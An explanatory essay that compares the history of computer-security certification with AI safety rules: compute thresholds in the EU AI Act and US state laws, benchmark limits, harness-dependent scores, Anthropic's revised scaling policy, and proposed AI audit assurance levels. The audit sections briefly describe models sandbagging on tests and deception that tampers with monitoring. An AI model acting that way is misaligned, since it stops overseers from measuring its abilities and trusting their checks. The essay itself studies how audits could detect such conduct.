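The same test also illustrates the loss of depth. The profile requires at least 256 possible positions in memory, but a system that used only 100 would still place a program differently on the two machines 99 times out of 100, so this comparison would rarely catch it. A prescribed test shows that a feature works in anticipated cases, but gives little evidence about whether an attacker can get around it. The reference monitor and the upper Orange Book classes were meant to answer that question.

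*Vendor Viewpoints (from a Lab)* (2013), by the evaluation laboratory atsec, also argued that lower costs come from less work, which means "less scrutiny and less assurance". atsec sells evaluations and had an interest in longer ones, but its point is hard to dispute for a product that nobody examines in any other way. Faigin adds that some protections the Orange Book spelled out, such as keeping running programs separate, are no longer explicit in the Common Criteria. People assume they are there, and he wonders whether anyone tests them.

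### Certified smart cards

Deep evaluation is most likely to work for smart cards, the small chips in bank cards, passports and identity cards, because they avoid most of the problems that defeated the Orange Book's upper classes. A chip does a limited job and runs little software, so evaluators can examine it closely and vendors can use formal methods. It changes less often than an operating system. The threat is also well defined, because a thief can take the card to a workshop and attack it directly. Banks and governments buy cards in large numbers and can insist on a certificate. European chip makers, laboratories and government agencies also maintain a shared list of attack methods, to which evaluators can add what they learn.

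Certification became normal in the smart-card market while vendors elsewhere were dropping out. By 2007, Anderson counted 26 profiles for smart cards, and one smart-card operating system had reached EAL6. He thought the profiles varied greatly in quality. An industry profile concentrated on keeping the chip's design secret, although most real attacks did not depend on knowing it. A German profile for doctors' and nurses' cards described the physical attacks in detail and matched each to a defence. Both profiles were for EAL4 with additions, so the level did not distinguish between them.

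Two discoveries show the limits of even this kind of evaluation. In October 2017, researchers led by a group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced a flaw, called ROCA, in a software library for chips made by Infineon, a large German manufacturer. The library created encryption keys with a hidden regularity, so someone who had only the public half of a key could work out the private half with far less computation than should have been needed. The chips had Common Criteria certificates at high levels. Estonia had issued about 750,000 identity cards with the flaw, and in November it suspended their digital certificates until the holders updated them.

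ROCA was partly a problem of scope. The Common Criteria do not cover the mathematical strength of encryption methods, as Anderson had pointed out nine years earlier. Evaluators could therefore examine closely whether the chip leaked its keys and give much less attention to whether the keys were strong.

EUCLEAK, which the French security firm NinjaLab published in September 2024, is harder to excuse. It also affected an Infineon library, used in products such as the YubiKey, a popular login device. The time one calculation took varied slightly with a secret value, so someone with physical access to the device and specialised equipment could measure the difference and recover a key. Smart-card laboratories exist to look for this sort of attack. NinjaLab said that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels.

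Eighty evaluations sound like eighty chances to find it. If each had had an independent 5 percent chance, the probability that all of them would miss it would be

$0.95^{80} \approx 0.017,$

or less than 2 percent. Either the chance was much lower than that, or the evaluations were not independent. The second is likely to be at least part of the explanation, because the standard lets evaluators reuse earlier results for a component that has not changed. Reuse saves a great deal of money, but it also means that a mistake in one evaluation can carry over into all the later ones.

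ROCA and EUCLEAK don't show that smart-card evaluation fails. They are well known partly because serious flaws in these chips are rare, while Microsoft fixes dozens of flaws in Windows every month. An attacker also needed the device and a laboratory to exploit EUCLEAK, whereas Blaster spread by itself. The record fits the view that deep evaluation helps when the product is small and the attacks are known. But it doesn't show how much the certificates contributed, because chip makers also have commercial reasons to be careful, and simple products have fewer flaws to begin with.

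A narrow evaluation can also miss attacks that work even when the chip is secure. European governments passed laws to recognise electronic signatures made with certified smart cards, but the evaluation did not cover the computer that shows people what they are signing. A Trojan horse on that computer could display one document and send another to the card, which would then produce a valid signature on the wrong document. Anderson says that such signatures were never widely adopted because no sensible person would agree to be bound by them.

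### The position in 2025 and 2026

The current edition of the Common Criteria, dated November 2022, includes rules for "exact conformance", under which a security target may claim only what the profile allows. Exact conformance began as an American policy and is now an option in the international standard, alongside the older approach in which vendors write their own claims and choose an assurance level.

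The European Union has kept more of the older approach. Its voluntary certification scheme, the EUCC, is based on the Common Criteria and began to apply on 27 February 2025. It has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which differ mainly in how capable an attacker the evaluators assume. The high level keeps deep evaluation, and its main candidates are smart cards and similar devices, where such evaluation has the best record.

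The EUCC also tries to fix the problem of patches. A vendor can have its patching process assessed together with the product, and can then release certain fixes without a full re-evaluation. Certificate holders must watch for new vulnerabilities and assess how they affect the product. Certificates normally last no more than five years, whereas the Windows 2000 certificate lasted almost ten. Certifiers can suspend or withdraw a certificate if a serious problem remains. Visa and the British authorities had no such duty in 2007. The scheme is too new for anyone to know how strictly certifiers will use these powers.

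Windows 11 now has a certificate of the narrow kind, based on the American operating system profile and add-on modules for functions such as wireless networking. The certificate covers named versions on named devices and rests on prescribed tests of features such as logins, encryption, memory protection and the checking of updates. Unlike C2, the profile also requires the vendor to explain how it delivers security fixes and how long that takes. Its general assurance requirements are close to EAL1, three levels below the Windows 2000 certificate. The newer certificate covers defences against internet attacks, which the 1999 profile assumed would not happen, but a buyer who compared only the levels would conclude that Windows had become less secure.

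## AI safety rules tied to one generation of models

Each Windows certificate was tied to something that later changed, such as a service pack, a list of computers or an assumption about who was on the network. Rules for AI models are also tied to details fixed when they were written. Legislators set a threshold of computing power for deciding which models to regulate, and evaluators chose sets of test problems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote down in advance what it would do as its models became more dangerous. All of these are only a few years old and are already proving hard to maintain.

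Lipner's warning was about computer security, and the officials and researchers who described the AI rules were not comparing them with the Orange Book. The parallels between the Orange Book and the AI rules are inferred from their histories, and some are much stronger than others.

### Where legislators drew the line

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

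That definition is hard to apply before a model has finished training, so the Act adds a numerical threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of that much training at tens of millions of euros.

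Three American states set their threshold ten times higher, at $10^{26}$. California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

In addition to a computation threshold, New York's original text required a model to have cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered any model derived from such a model by distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amended law dropped both clauses.

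### Working out a model's training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximate formula for the training compute $C$ of a standard large language model:

$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$

$P$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. The model needs roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and another four to work out how to adjust itself. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that makes

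$6 \times 10^{11} \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 9 \times 10^{24}.$

This model is 10 percent below the EU's threshold. Training it on two trillion more tokens would bring it to $1.02 \times 10^{25}$, just above the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, so the true figure for the original model could be anywhere from $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ to $1.17 \times 10^{25}$, and a developer who reports honestly could be on either side of the threshold.

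Real models also fall on both sides of the threshold. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an Austrian regulator's estimate that Llama 3 405B, which Meta released for anyone to download, took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. With about 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations for its main training run, a third of the threshold. Yet DeepSeek reported results close to those of OpenAI's best released model at the time.

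The harder question is which computation to include. Until 2024, nearly all of it went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. California's law expressly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its total, as the text of State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) shows. The Commission's general rule is to include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, but with a list of exceptions:

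| Computation | Does it count towards the EU's line? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private training data with a model, including data the developer throws away | Yes |
| Generating artificial training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the larger model from which this one was distilled | No |
| Training separate "reward models" that score the model's answers | No |
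| Experiments that only taught researchers better methods | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Running the finished model for users | No, because it isn't training |

Reinforcement learning can therefore push a model over the notification threshold. If the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model adds $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations of reinforcement learning, the total becomes $1.1 \times 10^{25}$, and the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. This also applies after release, because the Commission treats a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle.

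Distillation has the opposite effect. Suppose a company uses $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train a very large model, then uses that model to teach a smaller one, which has 50 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens. Training the smaller model takes $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Even counting the operations used to generate any private training data, it could stay below the $10^{25}$ threshold, although its teacher used 50 times that amount. New York's original law would have covered the smaller model.

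The last row of the table may matter most. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they usually do better on hard problems when they can write more. At two operations per parameter, the 100-billion-parameter model needs $2 \times 10^{14}$ operations to write 1,000 tokens and $2 \times 10^{16}$ to write 100,000. A customer who pays for the longer answer gets a more capable system with the same training compute. After 500 million long answers, the developer would have used $10^{25}$ operations to answer customers, more than it used for training, and none of them would count toward the model's training compute.

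The Orange Book's limit on covert channels, which was based on the speed of early-1980s terminals, has a similar weakness. Both limits use something easy to measure as a proxy for harm, with thresholds based on the equipment or methods of one period.

### How GPT-5 broke the pattern

Each earlier version of OpenAI's GPT models had used roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ operations of pre-training to continue the trend. But *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, which it outperformed at coding and many other tasks. Epoch AI stresses that the exact figures are uncertain.

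It attributes this to the move to reinforcement learning and other post-training, the work done on a model after pre-training. Until about September 2024, a typical model used 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques then made post-training so productive that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training achieves what previously took $200 million and $2 million.

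The same ratio can move a model below the EU's threshold. A model that used $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations for pre-training and $5 \times 10^{23}$ for post-training would be at about five times the threshold. A developer with the newer methods could match it with $5 \times 10^{24}$ and $5 \times 10^{23}$, a total of $5.5 \times 10^{24}$, or just over half the threshold. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies from one test to another. The techniques behind it appeared about a month after the AI Act entered into force.

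Other leading models followed the same pattern as GPT-5. Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest training runs had been growing fivefold each year. At that rate, it would have grown about 56-fold in the two and a half years after GPT-4 ($5^{2.5} \approx 56$), but most of the leading models of the period used less than three times as much computation as GPT-4, and the models with the most training were often not the best.

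GPT-5 did not necessarily escape regulation. Digital Magazin reports that, by the Commission's estimates, models of GPT-4's class were already above the European threshold of $10^{25}$. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether GPT-5 passed the American threshold of $10^{26}$, because OpenAI has not published the figure. Epoch AI also expected the dip in training compute to be temporary. Post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the total, and after that developers could expand it only by using much more compute overall. If so, the next leading models will be well above both thresholds.

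The count also omits much of a developer's computing. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. The EU's guidelines leave out experiments that lead to a more efficient method, even though these give the company a more capable model for the same number of operations.

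### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of the AI Act can reasonably reply that the Commission only uses the threshold to decide which models to look at first. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is not among the most advanced, though the developer bears the burden of proof and can't cite the model's safeguards as the reason. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* calls the framework future-proof because it assesses models by their capabilities and potential impact.

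The Commission can also change the number itself. Article 51 requires it to do so when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary, using a "delegated act", which doesn't require a new law. The Commission has already quickly revised a figure in its own guidelines. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that the draft proposed $10^{22}$ operations as the sign that a model is general-purpose, and that the final text of July 2025 raised this to $10^{23}$. The Commission had noticed that its examples below $10^{23}$ were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not think the law should cover.

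American legislators have been more cautious than the Commission but less rigid than the NCSC, which refused to reopen the Orange Book's wording. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this. Only the legislature can act on its advice. An earlier bill, Senate Bill 1047, would have gone further by having a new state agency set the computation threshold from 2027, according to a California Assembly analysis. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes Senate Bill 53 as its milder successor. An earlier version of Illinois's law, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence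 Safety Measures Act*, provides for yearly reports from 2029 that may recommend changes.

More and more ordinary models will pass the $10^{25}$ threshold as computing gets cheaper, which is a reason to raise it. But better methods may let some dangerous models stay below it, which is a reason to lower it. Digital Magazin makes the second objection, that an efficient design may develop more dangerous capabilities than a wasteful one just over the threshold. No single number can correct both errors, so the Commission has to correct at least one of them model by model, through exemptions or designations.

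Developers have every reason to ask for an exemption, but a model can be designated only if someone notices it. A developer that trains a model with $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations has no duty to notify the Commission, so officials or their scientific panel would have to learn from public tests or reports that the model was unusually capable. How well the filter works therefore depends on the quality of those people and tests.

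The system is only now getting its first real use. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that amendments in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but not the duties on general-purpose models. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to fine the developers of those models. By October it was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report on the Act's enforcement. The requests for this information don't imply that any company broke the rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the law could keep pace because it covers a model's whole life and a panel of 60 experts advises the Commission.

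### Tests that ran out

If computation is only a first filter, much of the remaining assessment depends on capability tests. The AI Act doesn't name specific tests, but requires developers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. The law therefore doesn't become outdated when a test does, though the people who apply it still need tests that work.

One of the best-known measures is the "time horizon" published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*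 listed a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Adding longer tasks would extend the scale only briefly. In METR's January figures, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, a model with a 16-hour horizon would be followed a year later by one at about 275 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. If the horizon doubled every four months instead, it would reach 128 hours, still more than three working weeks. To use such tasks, METR would need to know how long they take skilled people, and the most direct way to find out is to pay several people to spend weeks on each one.

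The ceiling matters less for a rule that only depends on whether a model has passed some threshold below it. A regulator who wants extra safeguards for any model that can do a day's work unaided can still use METR's tasks, although they no longer show how far the newest models exceed that threshold.

METR's tasks reached their limit because models improved at the abilities METR was measuring. The Orange Book became obsolete for a different reason: the market moved to workstations and networks, which its criteria were not written for. Operating systems never became so secure that A1 was too easy for them.

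SWE-bench Verified was a set of real programming problems from public software projects. A model passed a problem if its changes to the code passed automatic tests. Developers competed on the benchmark for about a year and a half before OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 and said that it had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* (The Decoder) and *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026) report that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

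That is about 82 problems. The 138 made up 27.6 percent of the benchmark, which therefore had 500 problems, at least 16 percent of them faulty. A model that solved everything correctly might have scored no more than about 84 percent. A model that scored higher could have done so partly by reproducing published solutions it had memorized. Near the top of the scale, a higher score therefore no longer necessarily meant that a model was better at programming.

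The comparison with the Orange Book is closer here, because the criteria themselves were at fault. NCSC evaluators had similar trouble with "named objects". OpenAI responded differently. It had helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and publicly abandoned it less than two years later, which was easy because no law depended on the benchmark. The AI Act allows the Commission to add benchmarks to its definition of the most advanced models. If the Commission had added SWE-bench Verified in 2025, it would have had to amend the rule within a year or so.

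### One model with two scores

A sound test can still leave doubt about what it measured. ARC-AGI-3, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments where it must work out the rules. People can solve all of the environments, but the best model at the time of publication scored 0.5 percent. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave OpenAI's newest model two scores, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

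The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the test to the model, carries out its moves and controls what the model can still see of its earlier moves. ARC Prize obtained the lower score with a standard harness, the same for every company, and the higher score with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing a model's memory of a long task. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), an article in The Next Web, objected to OpenAI's emphasis on the higher score.

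Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The standard harness is the fair way to compare models from different companies, and ARC Prize uses its result for like-for-like comparisons. The other harness better shows what a customer could achieve by using the model with OpenAI's software. A score for a bare model leaves out software that people will use with it, just as the NSA's first C2 rating for Windows NT left out networking.

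In a safety test, the choice of harness has more serious consequences. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for models that complete 80 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and a model got the two ARC-AGI-3 scores on those tasks. It would be exempt with the standard harness but would complete 99.9 percent of the tasks with the other. An operating system vendor wanted its most favourable configuration to pass, but an AI developer may want a weaker result in a test for dangerous abilities, because that means fewer obligations. The rule would have to specify the harness, and the strongest one available is the safer choice for an upper limit on danger. But anyone can write a better harness after the test, and the score then understates what the model can do.

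California's law deals with part of this by requiring a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a model. It leaves each large developer to explain in its own safety framework how it decides what counts as substantial. The NCSC's scheme for maintaining ratings also had no objective measure of substantial change. A change to the harness may leave all the model's parameters unchanged.

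### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level specified the safeguards needed for models with a given degree of danger. Anthropic promised to pause if a model became more dangerous before the matching safeguards were ready.

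Anthropic knew that it was writing the policy for models that did not yet exist. It left the fourth level largely undefined and promised to specify it before training a model that reached the third. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the third level's safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, although it had not established that the model needed them.

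Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now publishes reports on its models' risks and roadmaps of its planned safety work. Most importantly, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* both describe this change.

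Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company could not meet some of the requirements for the higher levels.

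Critics replied that a promise to pause is useful only when a company has strong reasons not to pause, so a promise that lapses whenever rivals are close behind fails in the situation for which people wanted it. In *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a *Time* article from February 2026, Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never reach a point at which anyone has to raise the alarm.

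Technical ageing explains only part of this. It accounts for the uncertainty about thresholds, because levels that looked distinct in 2023 turned out to be hard to tell apart in real models. But the argument about competitors would have been just as strong if the levels had worked perfectly. That argument resembles IBM's choice of speed over a C2 requirement in 1984. The NCSC could respond to IBM's choice by giving RACF a lower rating, whereas Anthropic wrote its own policy and decided when to change it.

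Unlike the Orange Book, which was too hard to change, Anthropic's policy was too easy to change. The company could correct a bad threshold in weeks, but it could remove an inconvenient one just as quickly.

California's law had been in force for less than eight weeks when Anthropic made the change. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company defines its danger thresholds, but the law doesn't set any. A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It can therefore lower a threshold, explain why and still comply. An auditor checking the company against its framework would then use the lower threshold.

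## Auditing and certifying AI developers

California's law doesn't require anyone outside the company to do that checking. Under a newer Illinois law, the largest AI developers must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. California and the White House have each added a voluntary scheme, and the European Union is preparing technical standards for risky uses of AI. The table compares the four as they stood in early October 2026.

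| | Illinois audit law | California's SB 813 | White House Accord | EU rules for high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the check | The company's compliance and internal controls | AI systems and models | The company's safety controls | One AI system for one kind of use, and its maker's quality management |
| Yardstick | The law's disclosure rules and the company's own framework | State law | Whether the controls work as intended | The AI Act's requirements, usually through technical standards |
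| Examiner | An independent auditor the company chooses | An independent verification organisation | An external auditor or evaluator | The maker itself for most uses, an approved outside body for some |
| Who pays | The company | Presumably the developer | Presumably the company | The maker |
| After a change to the model | A new public report, but no new audit until the next yearly one | Probably for the state agency to settle | Monitoring continues, with no rule about a new audit | A new assessment if the change is substantial |
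| Force | Law; audits from January 2028 | Voluntary; from January 2027 | Voluntary; signed 29 September 2026 | Law; from December 2027 and August 2028 |

### The Illinois audit

The audit duty applies only to developers that have trained a model above the state's $10^{26}$ threshold and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has a comparable duty. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 before passing the bill, and that they amended the audit provisions after hearing concerns from Anthropic and others.

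The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed requires the auditor's report to describe whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over them. The report must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe their methods. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

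The auditor can see all "reasonably necessary" material, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. But the company may forbid copying, restrict note-taking, and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. The state's copy of the report can also have redactions.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each new model on questions about biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model answers more than 60 percent correctly. A model scores 58 percent and the company releases it without the safeguards. The auditor checks the records and finds full compliance. Even if the questions were poorly chosen, or a 40 percent threshold would have been safer, the auditor has no duty to say so. But the law requires each company to describe in its framework how it takes account of national and international standards, so the criteria auditors check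 against could become firmer as such standards appear.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. According to Latham & Watkins, the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

### California, the White House and the European Union

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the same day. The office of Senator McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, describes it as a voluntary framework, under the state's Government Operations Agency, for organisations with suitable expertise and credible methods to assess AI systems and models. CIO Dive reports that these organisations will check compliance with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. An early version of AB 1405, analysed by the California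 Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025), set minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute, so such a registry could affect audits beyond those under SB 813.

An earlier version of SB 813 was more ambitious. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for checking that a system met its legal requirements and the other for recognising systems that went well beyond them. The commission would also have had procedures for suspending or removing auditors. The signed law puts an existing agency in charge instead.

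The White House Accord is two pages long. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers:

1. The company has controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
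3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The third layer involves a harder question than the Illinois audit does, because a company can follow its framework exactly and still have controls that fail. But the accord creates no legal duty, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a line that allows for these steps to become law "over time".

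The European scheme is the closest of the four to the Common Criteria, because it assesses a particular product before sale. It applies to uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, and is separate from the rules on general-purpose models. A product that follows an officially recognised technical standard is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed their deadlines for writing these standards, and the Commission gave this as a reason for postponing the scheme's requirements. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

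One difficulty for the standards bodies is that several companies usually contribute to one AI product. One company trains the general model, another adapts it and a third sells the result. Yoo argues in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* that standards are essential here partly because they clarify who is responsible for what.

### What Baker and Martin take from cybersecurity

Starting in December 2024, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI gathered experts from eight fields, including aviation, medicines and nuclear energy, and published their case studies on what those fields can teach people who test AI systems. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, wrote about cybersecurity in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. He thinks that setting standards and testing systems against them is still the closest thing cybersecurity has to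 an answer, but that it has been "at best a partial success". He attributes its failures partly to politics.

Baker also argued that early design choices carry the "DNA" of their historical moment and are hard to undo later, according to Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*.

Ciaran Martin, who founded and first led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (unrelated to the American NCSC), is more hopeful about acting early. In a 2025 interview on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, he says that people built the internet without security in mind, but that governments can set standards for newer technologies such as AI from the start. He also warns against making every organisation meet the same standards. Fifteen years earlier, British guidance had told small firms living from week to week to defend themselves as if against a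 hostile state, which they were never going to do.

The NCSC's refusal to reopen the Orange Book's wording supports Baker's view on timing. Martin's advice would be safer to follow if the standard's authors could change it quickly. In *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, thinks that cybersecurity eventually found such standards by designing for uncertainty.

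The usual example is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework of 2014, which the Federation of American Scientists presents as a model for turning voluntary AI guidance into binding rules. Martin reduces such frameworks to five steps: work out what matters most, protect it, detect intruders, limit the damage and recover. These steps have aged well because they don't mention any particular technology, but they also don't specify how well a product must resist attack. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) describes a shift at NIST from engineering standards to open-ended frameworks.

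Microsoft has an interest in the rules under discussion because it would have to comply with them and sells both AI products and tools for testing AI. Its overview highlights the benefits of flexible rules fitted to particular uses, which would move some of the burden from companies that build general models to those that apply them. A sceptical history of compulsory testing may suit Microsoft too. Lipner, who reached a similar verdict, had also worked there, so Schaefer and Faigin give more independent support.

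The overview classifies cybersecurity as a field with adaptive rules, unlike aviation or medicines, where strict tests before sale give strong assurance but change slowly. That classification fits cybersecurity today, but in the 1980s the field had its own strict pre-sale test, the Orange Book.

### Four levels of confidence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes grading AI audits by how much confidence they justify, using AI Assurance Levels (AALs). It stresses that its cost estimates are very uncertain. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI models, so they would gain from a larger market for audits.

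| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Several months | Some of the inner workings of several systems; logs, computing records and staff interviews | Problems outside the sampled areas; secret training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
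| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and training data; internal messages about safety | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the hardware up; unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-4, which they compare to verifying an arms treaty, might be possible by late 2027 with heavy investment.

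At AAL-2, the auditors would do most of the following:

1. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests to see whether it ran them as described.
2. They remove the model's safeguards and attack it, going beyond the standard tests, to find out what it could do if the safeguards failed.
3. They look inside the model for signs of sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could.
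4. They compare the statistical patterns in the outputs of the model under audit with those of the public one, to confirm that the two are the same.
5. They read release checklists and records of decisions, and interview staff in several departments to find out whether practice matches policy.

Buyers of Windows NT had to check for themselves whether their machines differed from the one the NSA had rated. The fourth step would catch this kind of difference.

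AALs grade only assurance, so an audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. No Orange Book class could express that result. The proposal separates assurance from the safeguards themselves, which Schell had insisted on combining in 1982. But AALs share a problem with the Common Criteria's EALs. A customer who sees "AAL-3" in an advertisement may mistake it for a safety grade, as buyers did with EAL4, when it describes only how thorough the audit was.

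Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. The single number also doesn't show how thoroughly auditors examined each one. They might examine a company's protection against theft in great depth and its social harms hardly at all. A separate level for each risk would be more informative, but four levels for each of four risks would allow $4^4 = 256$ combinations, which could be confusing. The National Research Council's committee had a similar worry about the European criteria.

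### Five years and seven weeks

Blacker, the A1 network system, went through five years of detailed evaluation. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many AI benchmarks, and the median time a model spends at the top of it is about seven weeks. If we treat that median as an average, the top model would change about 37 times during a five-year evaluation, and about ten times during the 17 months that MVS/ESA needed for its B1 rating.

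However, these figures measure different things. Customers may rely on a model long after it loses first place to a competitor, and its risks remain. Blacker's evaluators were also assessing a product still in development against the Orange Book's most demanding class, something no AI scheme yet attempts. And the seven-week figure doesn't measure how much of an evaluation could carry over from one model to the next.

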